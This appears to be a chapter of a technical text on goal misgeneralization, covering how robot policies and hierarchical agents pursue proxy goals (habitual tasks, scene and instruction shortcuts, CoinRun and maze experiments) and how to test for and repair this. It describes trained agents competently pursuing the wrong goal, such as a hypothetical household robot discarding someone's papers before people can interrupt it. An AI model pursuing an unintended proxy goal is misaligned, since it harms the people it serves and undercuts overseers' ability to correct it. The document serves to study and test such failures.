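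### A test with the scene held fixed

Ordinary success rates can't show this either if each scene comes with its own task. A worker that looks at the scene and does what people usually do there will score just as well as one that reads the command. A better test separates the two:

1. Choose a scene and list several goals that are feasible in it, including some that the worker never received there in training.
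2. Start the worker from the same state for each goal, and repeat each trial enough times to estimate a rate.
3. Record how often the worker achieves the commanded goal. Record separately how often it achieves the *habitual task*, the one it practised in that scene.
4. Run the same trials with the goal input removed.

A worker that is indifferent between goals should do well on each command, do its habitual task only when commanded, and head to no consistent destination without a command. In the maze, the engineer could place the robot at (8, 0), in the middle of the first leg, and command six units right, then six units left. If the robot walks right both times, it has a habit of going right. Setting the displacement to zero doesn't test the robot without a goal, because it commands the robot to stand still.

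Such a test must use changes that require the worker to act differently to succeed. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) separate *nuisance* changes, such as a rewording or a new colour, from *counterfactual* changes, which call for a different movement. The two robot policies they tested scored higher on every nuisance change than on any counterfactual change in the same set of tasks. Averaging the two kinds into one robustness score largely hides the policies' failure on counterfactual changes.

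*Instructions Before Actions* (2026) extends the method from robot arms to driving models at road junctions. It freezes the camera frames and the car's recent motion at 15, 5 and 0 metres before the stop line, then queries the model with every legal manoeuvre and with no instruction.

### LIBERO-CF: a new instruction in a familiar scene

Researchers have run this kind of test most thoroughly on vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are robot policies that turn camera images and a language instruction into movements. A VLA can be the worker in a hierarchical robot, with the controller's subtask as its instruction. Most VLAs learn by copying human demonstrations, so their training doesn't reward them for following the instruction.

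In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) took released models already trained on LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tabletop tasks for a robot arm, and ran them without instructions. π0.5 succeeded on 96.9% of the standard tasks with instructions and still succeeded on 51.7% without them. OpenVLA-OFT completed 98.4% of one group of tasks with instructions and 98.2% without them.

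Fang and colleagues then built LIBERO-CF, which keeps the LIBERO scenes but assigns other feasible tasks. It has 50 tasks in four suites. One suite targets objects that were only background in training, one targets different objects, one requires several steps, and one adds objects the models had never seen in their LIBERO training. Each model attempted each task 50 times. They recorded whether the gripper touched the requested object and whether the robot completed the task, and scored the old training task in the same way.

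| Model | Standard tasks | Standard tasks, no instruction | New task: touches the right object | New task: completes it | New task given: completes the old one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 4.7% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 18.5% | 28.8% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 51.7% | 30.8% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

When given a new instruction, π0.5 did the old task more than four times as often as the new one. If a perfect policy could complete all of these tasks, π0.5's $\delta$ on them is at least 0.87, and higher for the worst goals. Its average shortfall on the standard tasks is about 0.03.

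π0 shows why the test needs both a changed goal and a missing one. Without an instruction it completed only 18.5% of the standard tasks, which looks like healthy dependence on language. But when the instruction named a different task, it did the old one 45% of the time. An empty instruction is itself an unfamiliar input, so a low score may only mean that the model was confused.

The failure also varies between models and tasks. Overall, a fourth model, X-VLA, completed 13.8% of the new tasks and 39.3% of the old ones. But on the suite of multi-step tasks, it followed the new instruction 47.6% of the time and did the old task instead only 9.1% of the time.

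Some of these failures reflect a lack of skill, since the new tasks may need grasps the model never practised. To see how much habit contributes, Fang and colleagues removed the object the model habitually acted on from the scenes in one test suite and kept the instructions the same. π0.5's success rate rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. Some of that gain may come from less cluttered scenes, but most of it probably comes from skill the model already had and had been using on the wrong object.

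The same thing happened on a real robot arm. Fang and colleagues trained π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of picking up the middle one of three identical cups, and one demonstration each for the left and right cups. The robot went for the middle cup in 8 of 10 trials when asked for the left one, and in 7 of 10 when asked for the right one. It successfully picked up the middle cup in all 15 of those trials. In another scene, it had learned to put an apple and then a banana on a tray. When told to move only the apple, it often added the banana too.

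In a hierarchical robot, the log for such a trial would show a correct command followed by a skilful movement towards something else. The worker takes a goal as input but still has a proxy goal of its own. This changes the analysis of wrong goals, because a worker with a strong habit can fail to carry out a good command or, by luck, a bad one.

### Why a model can learn to ignore its instruction

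Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, trained a VLA on LIBERO without ever showing it an instruction, whereas Fang and colleagues had removed the instruction only at test time. It scored 90.2%, 99.6% and 86.0% on three of LIBERO's four groups of tasks, close to the 97.8%, 98.8% and 92.0% of a normally trained model. On the fourth, LIBERO-Goal, it scored 9.8%, while the normally trained model scored 97.4%.

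In LIBERO-Goal, ten tasks share one scene, so 9.8% is about what a model would get by picking a task at random. In the other groups, the scene usually gives the task away. Lian and colleagues express this with an inequality from information theory:

$$I(\ell; a \mid v) \le H(\ell \mid v).$$

The left side measures how much information the instruction $\ell$ adds about the action $a$ once we have seen the image $v$. The right side measures how uncertain the instruction is given the image. If every scene has one task, the right side is zero, so the demonstrations contain nothing that a model could learn only by reading the instruction. If ten tasks are equally common in a scene, the right side is $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits.

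The argument also applies to goals that aren't expressed in language. In the first leg of the maze, HIRO's trained controller mostly commands "right", so a worker that ignored the command and always walked right would earn almost the same reward as one that followed it. HIRO's worker sees more varied commands early in training, which should help it learn to follow them, but the final reward doesn't show how much of that ability it kept.

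### Following the words to the wrong place

A model can also fail by responding to its instruction in the wrong way. Chen and colleagues ran π0.5 on 381 trials with altered scenes or instructions and labelled what the robot did. It repeated familiar behaviour in 69% of trials, either the original task, another task from training, or a mixture. It did what the change required, or nearly so, in 27%, and its movements became incoherent in only 4%. When the instruction changed, the robot sometimes switched to a different memorized task, so the words clearly had an effect, but they determined which stored routine it ran rather than which object in view it acted on.

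The arm kept using its cameras while it carried out the wrong routine. In nine trials, Chen and colleagues swapped two objects and shifted their positions slightly. Each time, the arm adjusted to the shift and tracked the object that was now in the target's old place. Good visual control therefore isn't evidence that a worker has picked the right target.

*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026) compared six vision-language-action models (VLAs) by recording where the gripper first closed. When the scene stayed the same but the instruction named a different object, OpenVLA-OFT and TurboVLA went to the location from the scene's original task every time, and SmolVLA did so in 167 of 200 trials. The paper calls this a *scene shortcut*. The three models of the π family mostly took an *instruction shortcut*, going to where the requested object had stood in training. π0.5 did this in 157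 of 200 trials and closed on the requested object in 2.

This seems to conflict with LIBERO-CF, where π0.5 mostly carried out the scene's old task. The instructions may explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues used instructions that the models had learned in other scenes, so the models could go to a remembered location. Many LIBERO-CF instructions name objects that appeared in training only as background or not at all. A thorough test therefore needs both a new goal in a familiar scene and a familiar goal whose object has moved.

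Zhang and colleagues also looked inside π0.5 to see whether it could still locate an object they had moved. The model's attention for the object's name moved with the object, but the arm usually went to the old place, which had become a proxy goal for the worker. The instruction can affect the action directly or through the image, where the model matches the name to an object. Blocking the route through the image cut correct reaches from 29 in 200 to 0, while blocking the direct route raised them to 64. In the original scenes, the robot still reached the object in 199 of 200 trials with the direct route blocked.

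Other shortcuts link a word to a movement. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests models on instructions whose movements they have already practised, so missing motor skill can't explain a failure. GR00T-N1.6 picked the correct object out of two 100% of the time when the instruction gave a position, but only 5% when it gave a colour. The red object had been at the bottom in training, and the word "red" seemed to trigger a downward reach even after the object had moved to the top. Guessing would give 50%, so a score of 5% is strong evidence that the model consistently follows a rule.

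A worker can respond to changes in its goal without following the goal correctly. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) corrupts instructions in five ways and traces where the change affects action generation inside π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. Such tracing can show that an instruction affects the action, but not that the action is the right one. The effect can also depend on the exact image. In the *LA4VLA* (2026) tests, a policy moved in clearly different directions for opposite instructions when it saw the usual image, but the two movements were hard to tell apart when it saw another image from the same scene.

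### Repairs through training data

The information-theoretic argument suggests giving each scene several tasks. *CAST* (Glossop, Chen et al., 2025) does this without collecting new demonstrations. Given a moment from an existing recording, a vision-language model generates another instruction the robot could have followed and a simple command such as "turn left". A separate policy that accepts only simple commands then generates the movement. This produces a *counterfactual label*, an instruction and action that fit the scene but are not in the recording.

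Human judges found only about 70% of these labels correct, yet training on them roughly doubled success, both for a wheeled robot following directions and for an arm working among distracting objects. Without distractors, the arm did no better than before, because the task was already clear from the scene. The comparison model for navigation was trained on descriptions of what the robot had actually done, which is a language version of hindsight relabelling, and it largely ignored its instructions. Relabelling past behaviour adds goals to the data, but it doesn't add new behaviours to scenes where the robot only ever did one thing.

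Chen and colleagues kept the instruction the same and added training scenes in which it requires a different movement. With a matching change to the training loss, π0.5's success rate after objects swapped places rose from 36% to 59%. On a real arm, success at unseen positions rose from 3 in 40 to 35 in 40 with the same number of demonstrations. The model must be able to see which movement each scene requires. In an early attempt, the team mirrored some scenes front to back, which changed the required movement but left the images looking much alike, and success on the ordinary tasks fell from 94% to 24%.

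Even a little training on a goal helps the worker follow it. In the tests by Fang and colleagues, π0.5 never put a cup in a basket when its training data included only the habitual task for that scene. After two demonstrations of the basket task, it succeeded in 8 of 10 trials.

Lian and colleagues changed the training objective instead of the data. Their method, LangForce, rewards the model when its internal representation of the action makes the instruction easier to predict than it is from the image alone. Average success on 24 simulated household tasks rose from 47.8% to 52.6%. On a real arm picking out one of four vegetables, it rose from 59% to 81%. These figures measure success at the requested task, so some of the improvement may come from better handling of objects as well as better instruction following.

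### Repairs while the robot is running

Fang and colleagues also tried to strengthen the instruction without retraining the model. Their *counterfactual action guidance* calculates one action with the instruction and one without, then exaggerates the difference:

$$a = a_{\text{without}} + \omega\,(a_{\text{with}} - a_{\text{without}}).$$

Suppose the habitual object is on the left and the requested one is on the right. The arm would move 4 cm left without an instruction and only 2 cm left with one. If $\omega$ is 1.5, the arm moves 1 cm left, and if $\omega$ is 3, it moves 2 cm right. Fang and colleagues used 1.5 for π0.5 and 3 for OpenVLA-OFT, because larger values make movements less accurate.

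On LIBERO-CF, guidance raised π0.5's success rate on the new tasks from 13.2% to 16.8%, or to 21.7% when a separately trained model supplied the action predicted without an instruction. With that separate model, the robot still did the old task 36.2% of the time, down from 60.9%. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate rose only from 0.4% to 2.1%. Guidance can't create a missing skill. It also increased the time per decision from 80 to about 130 milliseconds.

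Zhang and colleagues tested the version without extra training on more benchmarks and found that it can make performance worse. π0.5's success on the standard LIBERO tasks fell from 96.7% to 87.7%. After objects had moved, the arm also reached them slightly less often, though for a can of soup, correct reaches fell from 21 in 50 to 5. Exaggerating the effect of the whole instruction also increases its tendency to send the arm to the remembered place.

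Their own method strengthens the route through the image and suppresses the direct one. It raised success from 16.6% to 40.8% in one group of tasks with moved objects, while success on the standard tasks fell only slightly, to 95.2%. The method changes none of the model's parameters, so the added successes came from skills that π0.5 already had. By Shah and colleagues' definition, at least the failures that the method corrected happened because the worker pursued the wrong goal, not because it lacked the ability.

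None of these repairs fully removes a worker's bias toward some goals, and one that weakens a scene shortcut can strengthen an instruction shortcut. Neither a goal input nor a good score on one benchmark is enough to show that a worker will follow its controller. Engineers have to test the worker on the goals and scenes it will encounter, and test it again after every repair.

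## Testing whether the controller chooses the intended goals

Once a worker reliably follows the controller's commands, the agent's behaviour depends on which commands the controller gives. A controller can choose well on every training attempt and badly afterwards, because more than one goal may be consistent with its training. To find out which goal the controller learned, an engineer has to test it in situations where the intended goal and its likely proxies call for different commands.

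### Why good training results leave the goal open

Shah and colleagues give the example of a program that books flights for a user called Alice. The program scores each flight by its price, its number of stops and whether it flies at night, and looks for weights that reproduce Alice's past choices. Alice once chose a non-stop night flight priced at 7 over a one-stop night flight priced at 4 and a one-stop day flight priced at 8. Her real weights are −1 per unit of price, −5 per stop and −3 for flying at night, so the flights score −10, −12 and −13. But with weights of 1, −5 and 2 they score 9, 1 and 3, so the same flight still scores highest. A program that learned the second set of weights would book expensive night flights whenever it could choose between several non-stop flights.

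The maze controller is in the same position if its target never moves. Moving the target occasionally may not be enough either. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, call a training level *distinguishing* if a policy can pursue the proxy perfectly there and still fall well short on the intended goal. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1 and a share $\alpha$ of the levels are distinguishing. A policy that always pursues the proxy loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level and nothing on the others, so it loses at most $\alpha$ on average. Training only gets within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return, so it can end with the proxy policy if $\alpha \le \varepsilon$. For example, if the target moves in 1% of attempts, ignoring the move lowers the average return by at most 0.01.

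The theorem shows that training can end with a proxy, but not that it will. Whether it does depends on which goals are easy to learn with the given network and training method. Langosco and colleagues expect a proxy to be easier to learn than the intended goal when it relies on simpler features or brings reward more often. In the maze, the far end is always in the same place, while a controller that goes to the target has to read the target's location from the input.

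*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that learned simple policies before the intended one. The agent had to find cheese in an open 11-by-11 grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of the episodes and anywhere in the rest. At first the agent moved up or left at random. Later it moved steadily towards the top-left, passing through the cheese where it could, and finally it headed straight for the cheese. Each transition was quick and followed a period in which performance hardly changed.

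Their theory describes an idealized learner that trades off a policy's *regret* $G$, its shortfall from the best possible return, against a measure of its complexity, $\lambda$. After $n$ attempts, the learner favours the policy with the lowest value of

$$nG + \lambda \log n.$$

A simple proxy policy therefore stays ahead of a more complex correct one until

$$\frac{n}{\log n} = \frac{\text{difference in complexity}}{\text{difference in regret}}.$$

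Suppose the complexities differ by 50. If the proxy's regret averages 0.1 per attempt, the learner switches to the intended goal after about 4,200 attempts. If the two goals diverge so rarely that the average regret is only 0.001, it switches after about 670,000 attempts. If they never diverge, it never switches. Nobody has proved how closely ordinary training follows this learner, but in the experiments complexity rose as regret fell, as the theory predicts.

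### Coins, cheese and keys

Langosco and colleagues ran the founding experiments on goal misgeneralization with agents that played simple video games from screen pixels. The agents became skilled by training on 100,000 generated levels, then played altered levels without further training.

| Game | Training levels | Altered levels | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin always at the right-hand end | Coin anywhere | Ran to the end, mostly ignoring the coin |
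| Maze with cheese | Cheese always in the upper right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the corner |
| Maze with a line | Yellow line anywhere | A red line and a yellow gem | Usually went to the gem |
| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, and doing so in more levels reduced it further. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training method. Their original agent earned almost the same reward when they made the coin invisible, so it was probably collecting coins only because it happened to run into them. When they varied the coin's position over the last fifth of each training level, the agent learned to find coins anywhere. For comparison, Langosco and colleagues changed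 the contrast of the image, which caused a capability failure instead.

The corner proxy in the maze was harder to remove. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within an increasingly large region around the corner. The agent kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

In a maze containing a yellow gem and a red line, the agent chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), favouring colour over shape. This figure excludes cases where the agent could reach the gem only by passing through the line. The result counts as goal misgeneralization only if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines, since the training reward was equally consistent with seeking yellow objects.

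The keys game shows how an agent can learn to pursue a means as a goal. The agent earned reward only for opening chests, but each chest needed a key, and keys were scarce in training. When keys were plentiful, it went out of its way to collect twice as many as it could use. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of its own keys at the top of the screen. A controller could easily learn a similar proxy, since each of its commands is only a step towards something else.

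The share of distinguishing levels needed to prevent a proxy goal varies between games, so the 2% figure from CoinRun is not a general rule. Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three similar games and varied the share from 0.001% to 10%. With ordinary training, the proxy persisted until the share reached about 10% in their versions of the cheese maze and the keys game. About 1% was enough in a maze where the proxy was a dish that normally held the cheese. On distinguishing levels, the agents' scores on the proxy goal stayed high while their scores on the intended goal fell, which shows that they had kept their skill.

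### How much depends on chance

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze. They traced the preference for colour to which colour channel an agent happened to use to find the goal, rather than to what networks find easy. The agents receive an image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. A yellow line shows up in both the red and the green grid, so an agent can learn to find it through either.

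Most agents still preferred a yellow gem to a red line, but many preferred the line when it was green, as if they were now choosing by shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek think these agents had learned to find yellow lines through the green grid. This explanation is incomplete, since an agent's preference between red and green lines accounted for a little over half of the variation in its choices between the gem and the red line. The agents differed only in their *random seed*, which sets the network's starting weights and the levels it trains on. Among 512 agents trained to find a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well.

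A test of one controller applies only to that controller, because another trained with the same code on the same task may have learned a different proxy.

Other experiments found that agents' choices were more predictable. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular shape and colour, some of them in two stages with a different object in each. They then had each agent choose one object from each of 276 pairs. By giving every object a single score, they could predict which object an agent would choose more often in 89.73% of held-out pairs. Shape usually affected the choice more than colour did, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues found.

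Goals from the first stage also persisted after the second, even when the second stage no longer rewarded them. Retraining a controller to correct its goal may therefore leave part of the old goal in place.

Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023), in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, studied a simple environment where they could specify some goals, but not others, as an explicit input. Their agents generally pursued a mixture of possible goals, and the choice between them was often inexplicable. Dorn et al. suggest that subtle features of the environment determine which goal an agent pursues. If a controller works like this, it could pass a test in one scene and fail in another that looks much the same to an engineer, so the test should cover many scenes.

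### Failures that nobody set out to produce

Many of these experiments were built to produce the failure, so they don't show how common it is. The coloured-spheres agent, which followed a misleading partner and visited the spheres in the wrong order, is an exception. According to an answer on the forum page *How hard was it to find the examples of goal misgeneralization?*, that failure appeared without any effort to produce it.

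The agent was never directly rewarded for following, but in training it lost much less reward by following its expert partner than by exploring. A controller that can observe its reward may still not change course when it makes mistakes. This agent received its most recent reward as an input, so it had direct evidence of its mistakes with the misleading partner, but it kept following and scored far worse than random movement would have.

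Shah and colleagues also produced a failure by running an agent for longer than in training. The agent had to collect apples while monsters chased it, and it could pick up shields to protect itself. In training, episodes lasted 25 steps and monsters were nearly always present. In episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps didn't have this problem. Tests of a controller should therefore include runs longer than those in training, because the agent's own success can put it in a situation it has never seen.

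### An actor that ignores its critic

Langosco and colleagues' agents had two parts, both built on the same image-processing network. The *actor* is the policy, and the *critic* is a value function. Training uses the critic's estimates to determine which of the actor's choices to reinforce. We might expect both parts to end up with the same goal.

Langosco and colleagues gave the critic 950 images from different stages of a CoinRun level, with and without a coin. Its value estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. The critic had apparently learned to value the wall at the end, which had always been next to the coin.

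They then replaced this wall with one that the agent could walk through. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, so an actor with the same goal would have stopped there or come back. Instead, the actor kept going right and passed through the wall all 114 times it reached it. Its proxy was "move right", while the critic's was "get to the wall". These were equivalent in training because the agent could not go past the wall.

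HIRO's controller also consists of an actor and a critic. The CoinRun result shows that inferring the controller's goal from the places to which the critic assigns high values can give the wrong answer. The critic shapes the actor during training, but the actor doesn't use it when choosing an action, so the actor could pursue a proxy even if the critic's values were perfectly correct. Those values can still suggest proxies to test, but only the controller's commands show what it will do.

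### Is the agent pursuing a goal at all?

To distinguish goal misgeneralization from a capability failure, Langosco and colleagues use a formal test, which asks whether an *agent* with some goal or a *device* with fixed responses better explains the recorded path $\tau$:

$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{device}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

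The left-hand sum runs over possible goals $R$. Each term is the probability that an agent with that goal would produce the path, weighted by how plausible the goal was beforehand, $\eta(R)$. The right-hand sum does the same for devices $d$. If the reward is low and the agent explanation is on average more probable, the test classifies the behaviour as goal misgeneralization.

Langosco and colleagues tested this in a 20-by-20 grid. The agents they considered head for a particular square but sometimes move at random. The devices they considered see only what is directly in front of them, such as a wall or an empty square, and have a fixed response to each. In the table, a smaller number means a better explanation.

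| Behaviour | $-\log p_{\text{agent}}$ | $-\log p_{\text{device}}$ | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal is in its usual place, and the path leads there | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| The goal has moved, and the path leads to the old place | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| The start has moved, and the path is random until it meets a memorized route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| The goal has moved, and the path leads to the new place | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

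For the path to the old place, the two numbers differ by 15.9, so the agent explanation is $e^{15.9}$, or about eight million, times more probable. The test also classifies a path to the new place as goal-directed, so we need the reward to tell that going to the old place is a mistake.

Langosco and colleagues scripted all four behaviours, so these results test the definition rather than a trained agent. They also say that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, and that it is hard to decide in advance how plausible each goal is. The test might be easier to apply to a hierarchical agent, because an engineer can log the controller's commands, list a few likely destinations, and see which one best predicts them.

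The stricter definition from Shah and colleagues also depends on the agent's capabilities. They provisionally count a model as capable of a task if, with a little tuning, it can learn the task quickly compared with learning from scratch.

### What experiments on hierarchies leave open

Nearly all these experiments used a single policy with no separate goal input. No published experiment appears to have deliberately given the controller of a goal-conditioned hierarchy a proxy goal and then recorded which goals it gave the worker, though a few come close.

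*On the benefits of pixel-based hierarchical policies for task generalization* (2024) tested agents in new mazes without retraining them. A two-level agent solved an L-shaped maze every time and an S-shaped one 60% of the time, while a single policy solved the L-shaped maze 90% of the time and the S-shaped one never. These success rates don't show which goals the controller set when the agent failed. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Advantage-Based Auxiliary Rewards* (2019) transferred both levels of an agent to a mirrored maze and a spiral one, then trained them further, so its results show how fast the agent adapted, not which goals it chose before that training.

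*Option-aware Temporally Abstracted Value for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces a failure to the controller. On long tasks, the worker did well when a perfect substitute for the controller chose its subgoals. But the suspected cause was inaccurate value estimates over long distances, which can produce bad subgoals even in familiar situations.

### An experiment with the maze robot

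The four-legged robot would be a good subject for the missing experiment. Its commands are easy to read, and HIRO's original training, with the target anywhere in the maze, provides a ready comparison. The experiment could go as follows:

1. Train the worker to reach points throughout the corridor from starting points throughout the corridor, without the target's location in its input. Test it on a range of commands from the same starting points, then freeze it.
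2. Train a controller with the target always at the far end, (0, 16), and the robot starting anywhere. Train others with the target somewhere else in 1%, 10% and 100% of attempts. Repeat each version with at least ten random seeds.
3. Move the target, and run every controller from many starting points without further training.
4. For each command, log the destination, the place the robot reaches before the next command, and the environment's reward. Also calculate the reward that the robot would have earned if the target were still at the far end.

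Freezing the worker is justified here because failures would be harder to interpret if it kept changing, although Nachum and colleagues found that freezing it made HIRO perform worse. The starting point varies in training so that only the target is new in the test. If a fault affects one in ten controllers, ten seeds have a 65% chance of including at least one controller with that fault, so detecting a rare fault would take many more seeds.

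Suppose the robot starts at (16, 8), halfway along the second leg of the corridor, and the target has moved to (0, 0). The new and old targets are both 24 units away along the corridor, in opposite directions, so the controller's first command shows which one it is sending the robot toward.

| Command | Where the robot ends up | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 6 units down, to (16, 2) | Near (16, 2), 18 units from the new target on foot | The intended goal |
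| 6 units up, to (16, 14) | Near (16, 14), 18 units from the old target and 30 from the new one | A wrong goal, competently pursued |
| 6 units up, then 6 down, over and over | Near each commanded place, then back again | A useless goal |
| 8 units left, to (8, 8), inside the wall | Against the wall, near (12, 8) | An infeasible goal |
| 6 units down, to (16, 2) | On its back, near (16, 7) | A failing worker |

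A single command is little evidence that a controller has learned the far end as a proxy. Its commands should lead there from most starting points, the robot should reach most of the commanded places, and the reward calculated for the old target should be high while the real reward is low. If the robot falls short of a commanded place, either the goal was infeasible or the worker failed. The map shows that a goal inside a wall is infeasible, but elsewhere feasibility depends on what the worker can do. *Online Self-Training for Co-Adaptation in Hierarchical Diffusion Policies* (2026) describes planners whose goals suit the task but lie beyond the worker's ability. If the worker reached the same place from the same position in the first step of the experiment, the goal was feasible and the worker failed.

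The environment's reward depends on straight-line distance, so it can't replace the rest of the log. The reward starts at about −17.9 and ends at −16 for a robot that walks all the way to the old target, or about −14.4 for one that gets stuck against the wall at (12, 8). Both results look like slight progress, and the stuck robot scores better than the one that skilfully pursued the wrong goal.

Heading for (0, 16) is also consistent with more than one proxy, since the controller might have learned to go to that place or just to follow the corridor in one direction. To distinguish these, the engineer could extend the last leg of the corridor beyond (0, 16), much as Langosco and colleagues let their agent walk through the wall. The controller should stop at (0, 16) if it has learned the place and carry on if it has learned the direction. Logging the critic's values at the same time would show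 whether they are consistent with the controller's commands.

Finally, the engineer should briefly retrain each failed controller with the target in new places. If the controller learns much faster than an untrained one, it meets Shah and colleagues' provisional test of capability, and the failure counts as goal misgeneralization under their definition.

The result is hard to predict, because a controller trained with a target that never moves has no chance to learn what the target's coordinates mean. Given new coordinates, it might issue the same commands as before and send the robot to the far end. It might also issue incoherent commands, which would be a capability failure in the controller. The versions trained with the target elsewhere in 1% or 10% of attempts are more informative, because those controllers have seen the coordinates change and have had some reason to use them. If even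 the 1% version reliably sends the robot to the new target, this kind of proxy is easier to prevent in the maze than it was in two of the three games that Abdel Sadek and colleagues built.

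## Estimating what a wrong goal costs when the worker is competent

Tests of a controller measure how often it chooses a wrong goal, such as once in ten attempts. Whether that rate is tolerable depends on how often the worker reaches the wrong goals and how much harm that does. A short calculation from these quantities shows when a better worker would make the whole agent worse.

### A simple model

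Suppose that the controller picks goal $g$ with probability $q(g)$, the worker reaches it with probability $p(g)$, and reaching it is worth $U(g)$. Failing is worth nothing. The expected value of an attempt is then

$$V = \sum_g q(g)\,p(g)\,U(g).$$

For example, a household robot should throw away rubbish (worth +10), but its controller sometimes chooses to throw away somebody's papers (worth −40). The table compares a weak worker, which reaches 30% of its goals, with a strong one, which reaches 95%.

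| Share of wrong goals | Value with the weak worker | Value with the strong worker |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 | 4.75 |
| 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | −1.5 | −4.75 |

If $p$ is the same for both goals and $w$ is the share of wrong choices, the formula becomes

$$V = p\,(10 - 50w).$$

The term in brackets is the average value of the controller's choices, and it doesn't depend on the worker's skill. The worker's skill therefore affects the size of the overall value, but not whether it is positive or negative. In general, if the right goal gains $G$ and the wrong one loses $L$, the system breaks even when the controller chooses the wrong goal a fraction $G/(G+L)$ of the time.

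Larger possible losses call for more testing. To be 95% confident that the share of wrong choices is below 20%, an engineer needs 14 attempts in a row without a wrong choice. If the wrong goal caused a loss of 1,000 instead of 40, the break-even share would be about 1%, and the engineer would need about 300 such attempts in a row. The test conditions also have to resemble those in which the robot will work.

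To put a number on $U$, we need a zero point. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, use the *baseline value*, which is the value of what happens if nobody deploys the agent. Even a useful agent can fall short of the best possible performance, which much theoretical work uses as its reference point. A robot that knocks over a vase also falls below the baseline, so judging how serious a loss is takes a second value. Marklund and colleagues use the *orthogonal value*, the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want, and measure a loss as a fraction of the distance between the two. If an arbitrary rearrangement of everything in the home would be worth −10,000, losing the papers covers 0.4% of that distance.

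A wrong goal can also be worth more than zero. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives the example of a system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. If the household robot's only mistake were using the wrong bin, and doing so were still worth +2, a better worker would help no matter how often the controller made that mistake.

### When skill varies

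The worker is rarely equally good at every goal. Suppose it reaches the rubbish 95% of the time but the papers only 30%. If the controller chooses the wrong goal 30% of the time, the value is now +3.05, and the break-even share of wrong choices rises to 44%. If the worker instead reaches the rubbish 60% of the time and the papers 95%, the break-even share falls to 14%.

The second case may be more realistic for a controller that has learned a proxy, because the worker has practiced the proxy's commands far more than those the intended goal now requires.

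Choices and skill also vary with the situation, so averages can mislead. Suppose that 90% of attempts are in familiar rooms, where the controller chooses wrongly 2% of the time and the worker reaches 95% of its goals. In the other 10%, the rooms are new, the controller chooses wrongly 80% of the time, and the worker reaches half its goals. The expected value is

$$0.9 \times 0.95 \times (9.8 - 0.8) + 0.1 \times 0.5 \times (2 - 32) \approx 6.2.$$

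The engineers then train the worker to reach 95% of its goals in new rooms as well. The value drops to about 4.8, even though 9.8% of all choices are wrong, well below the break-even point of 20%. It drops because the extra skill applies only in the new rooms, where most choices are wrong. Engineers should therefore calculate the break-even point separately for each kind of situation, especially before paying to make a worker more robust.

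### When failures cost something

A clumsy robot doesn't leave the room as it found it. If each failed attempt costs 2, perhaps for a broken glass, the value becomes

$$V = p\,(10 - 50w) - 2\,(1-p).$$

When the controller chooses the wrong goal 15% of the time, the weak worker's value is −0.65 and the strong worker's is about 2.3. Whether this controller is useful or harmful now depends on which worker it has.

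More skill helps whenever the average choice is better than a failure, which here means that fewer than 24% of choices are wrong. Between 20% and 24%, training the worker reduces the losses but can't make the robot worth running. At 22%, for example, the value rises from −1.7 to −1.05. If failures are worse than wrong goals, as they might be for a robot that carries boiling water, more skill always helps.

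*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) distinguishes harms caused by misdirected competence from those caused by incompetence. It notes that people mainly worried about AI takeover may object to a proposal precisely because it makes systems more competent. The formula shows why the two concerns can lead to opposite advice about the same worker. The right advice depends on how often the controller chooses the wrong goal and how much harm a failure does.

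### When commands are short

The model treats a wrong goal as one event. In many hierarchical agents, though, the controller pursues a goal through a series of short commands, and someone may intervene between them.

Suppose that the robot throws away the papers in ten piles, one per command, and each pile is worth −4. The worker always succeeds, and after each command there is a 30% chance that someone notices and stops the robot. The expected loss is

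$$4 \times \frac{1 - 0.7^{10}}{0.3} \approx 13,$$

instead of 40. If a more capable worker could clear the papers in two commands, the expected loss would be 34, because people would have only one chance to interrupt before the last of the papers were gone. Greater skill can therefore raise the cost of a wrong goal even when the success rate stays at 100%.

The expected loss also depends on when the harm happens. It is only 1.6 if the robot spends nine commands collecting the papers and shreds them all on the tenth, but the full 40 if it shreds them all on the first, because later chances to correct the goal can't undo the shredding.

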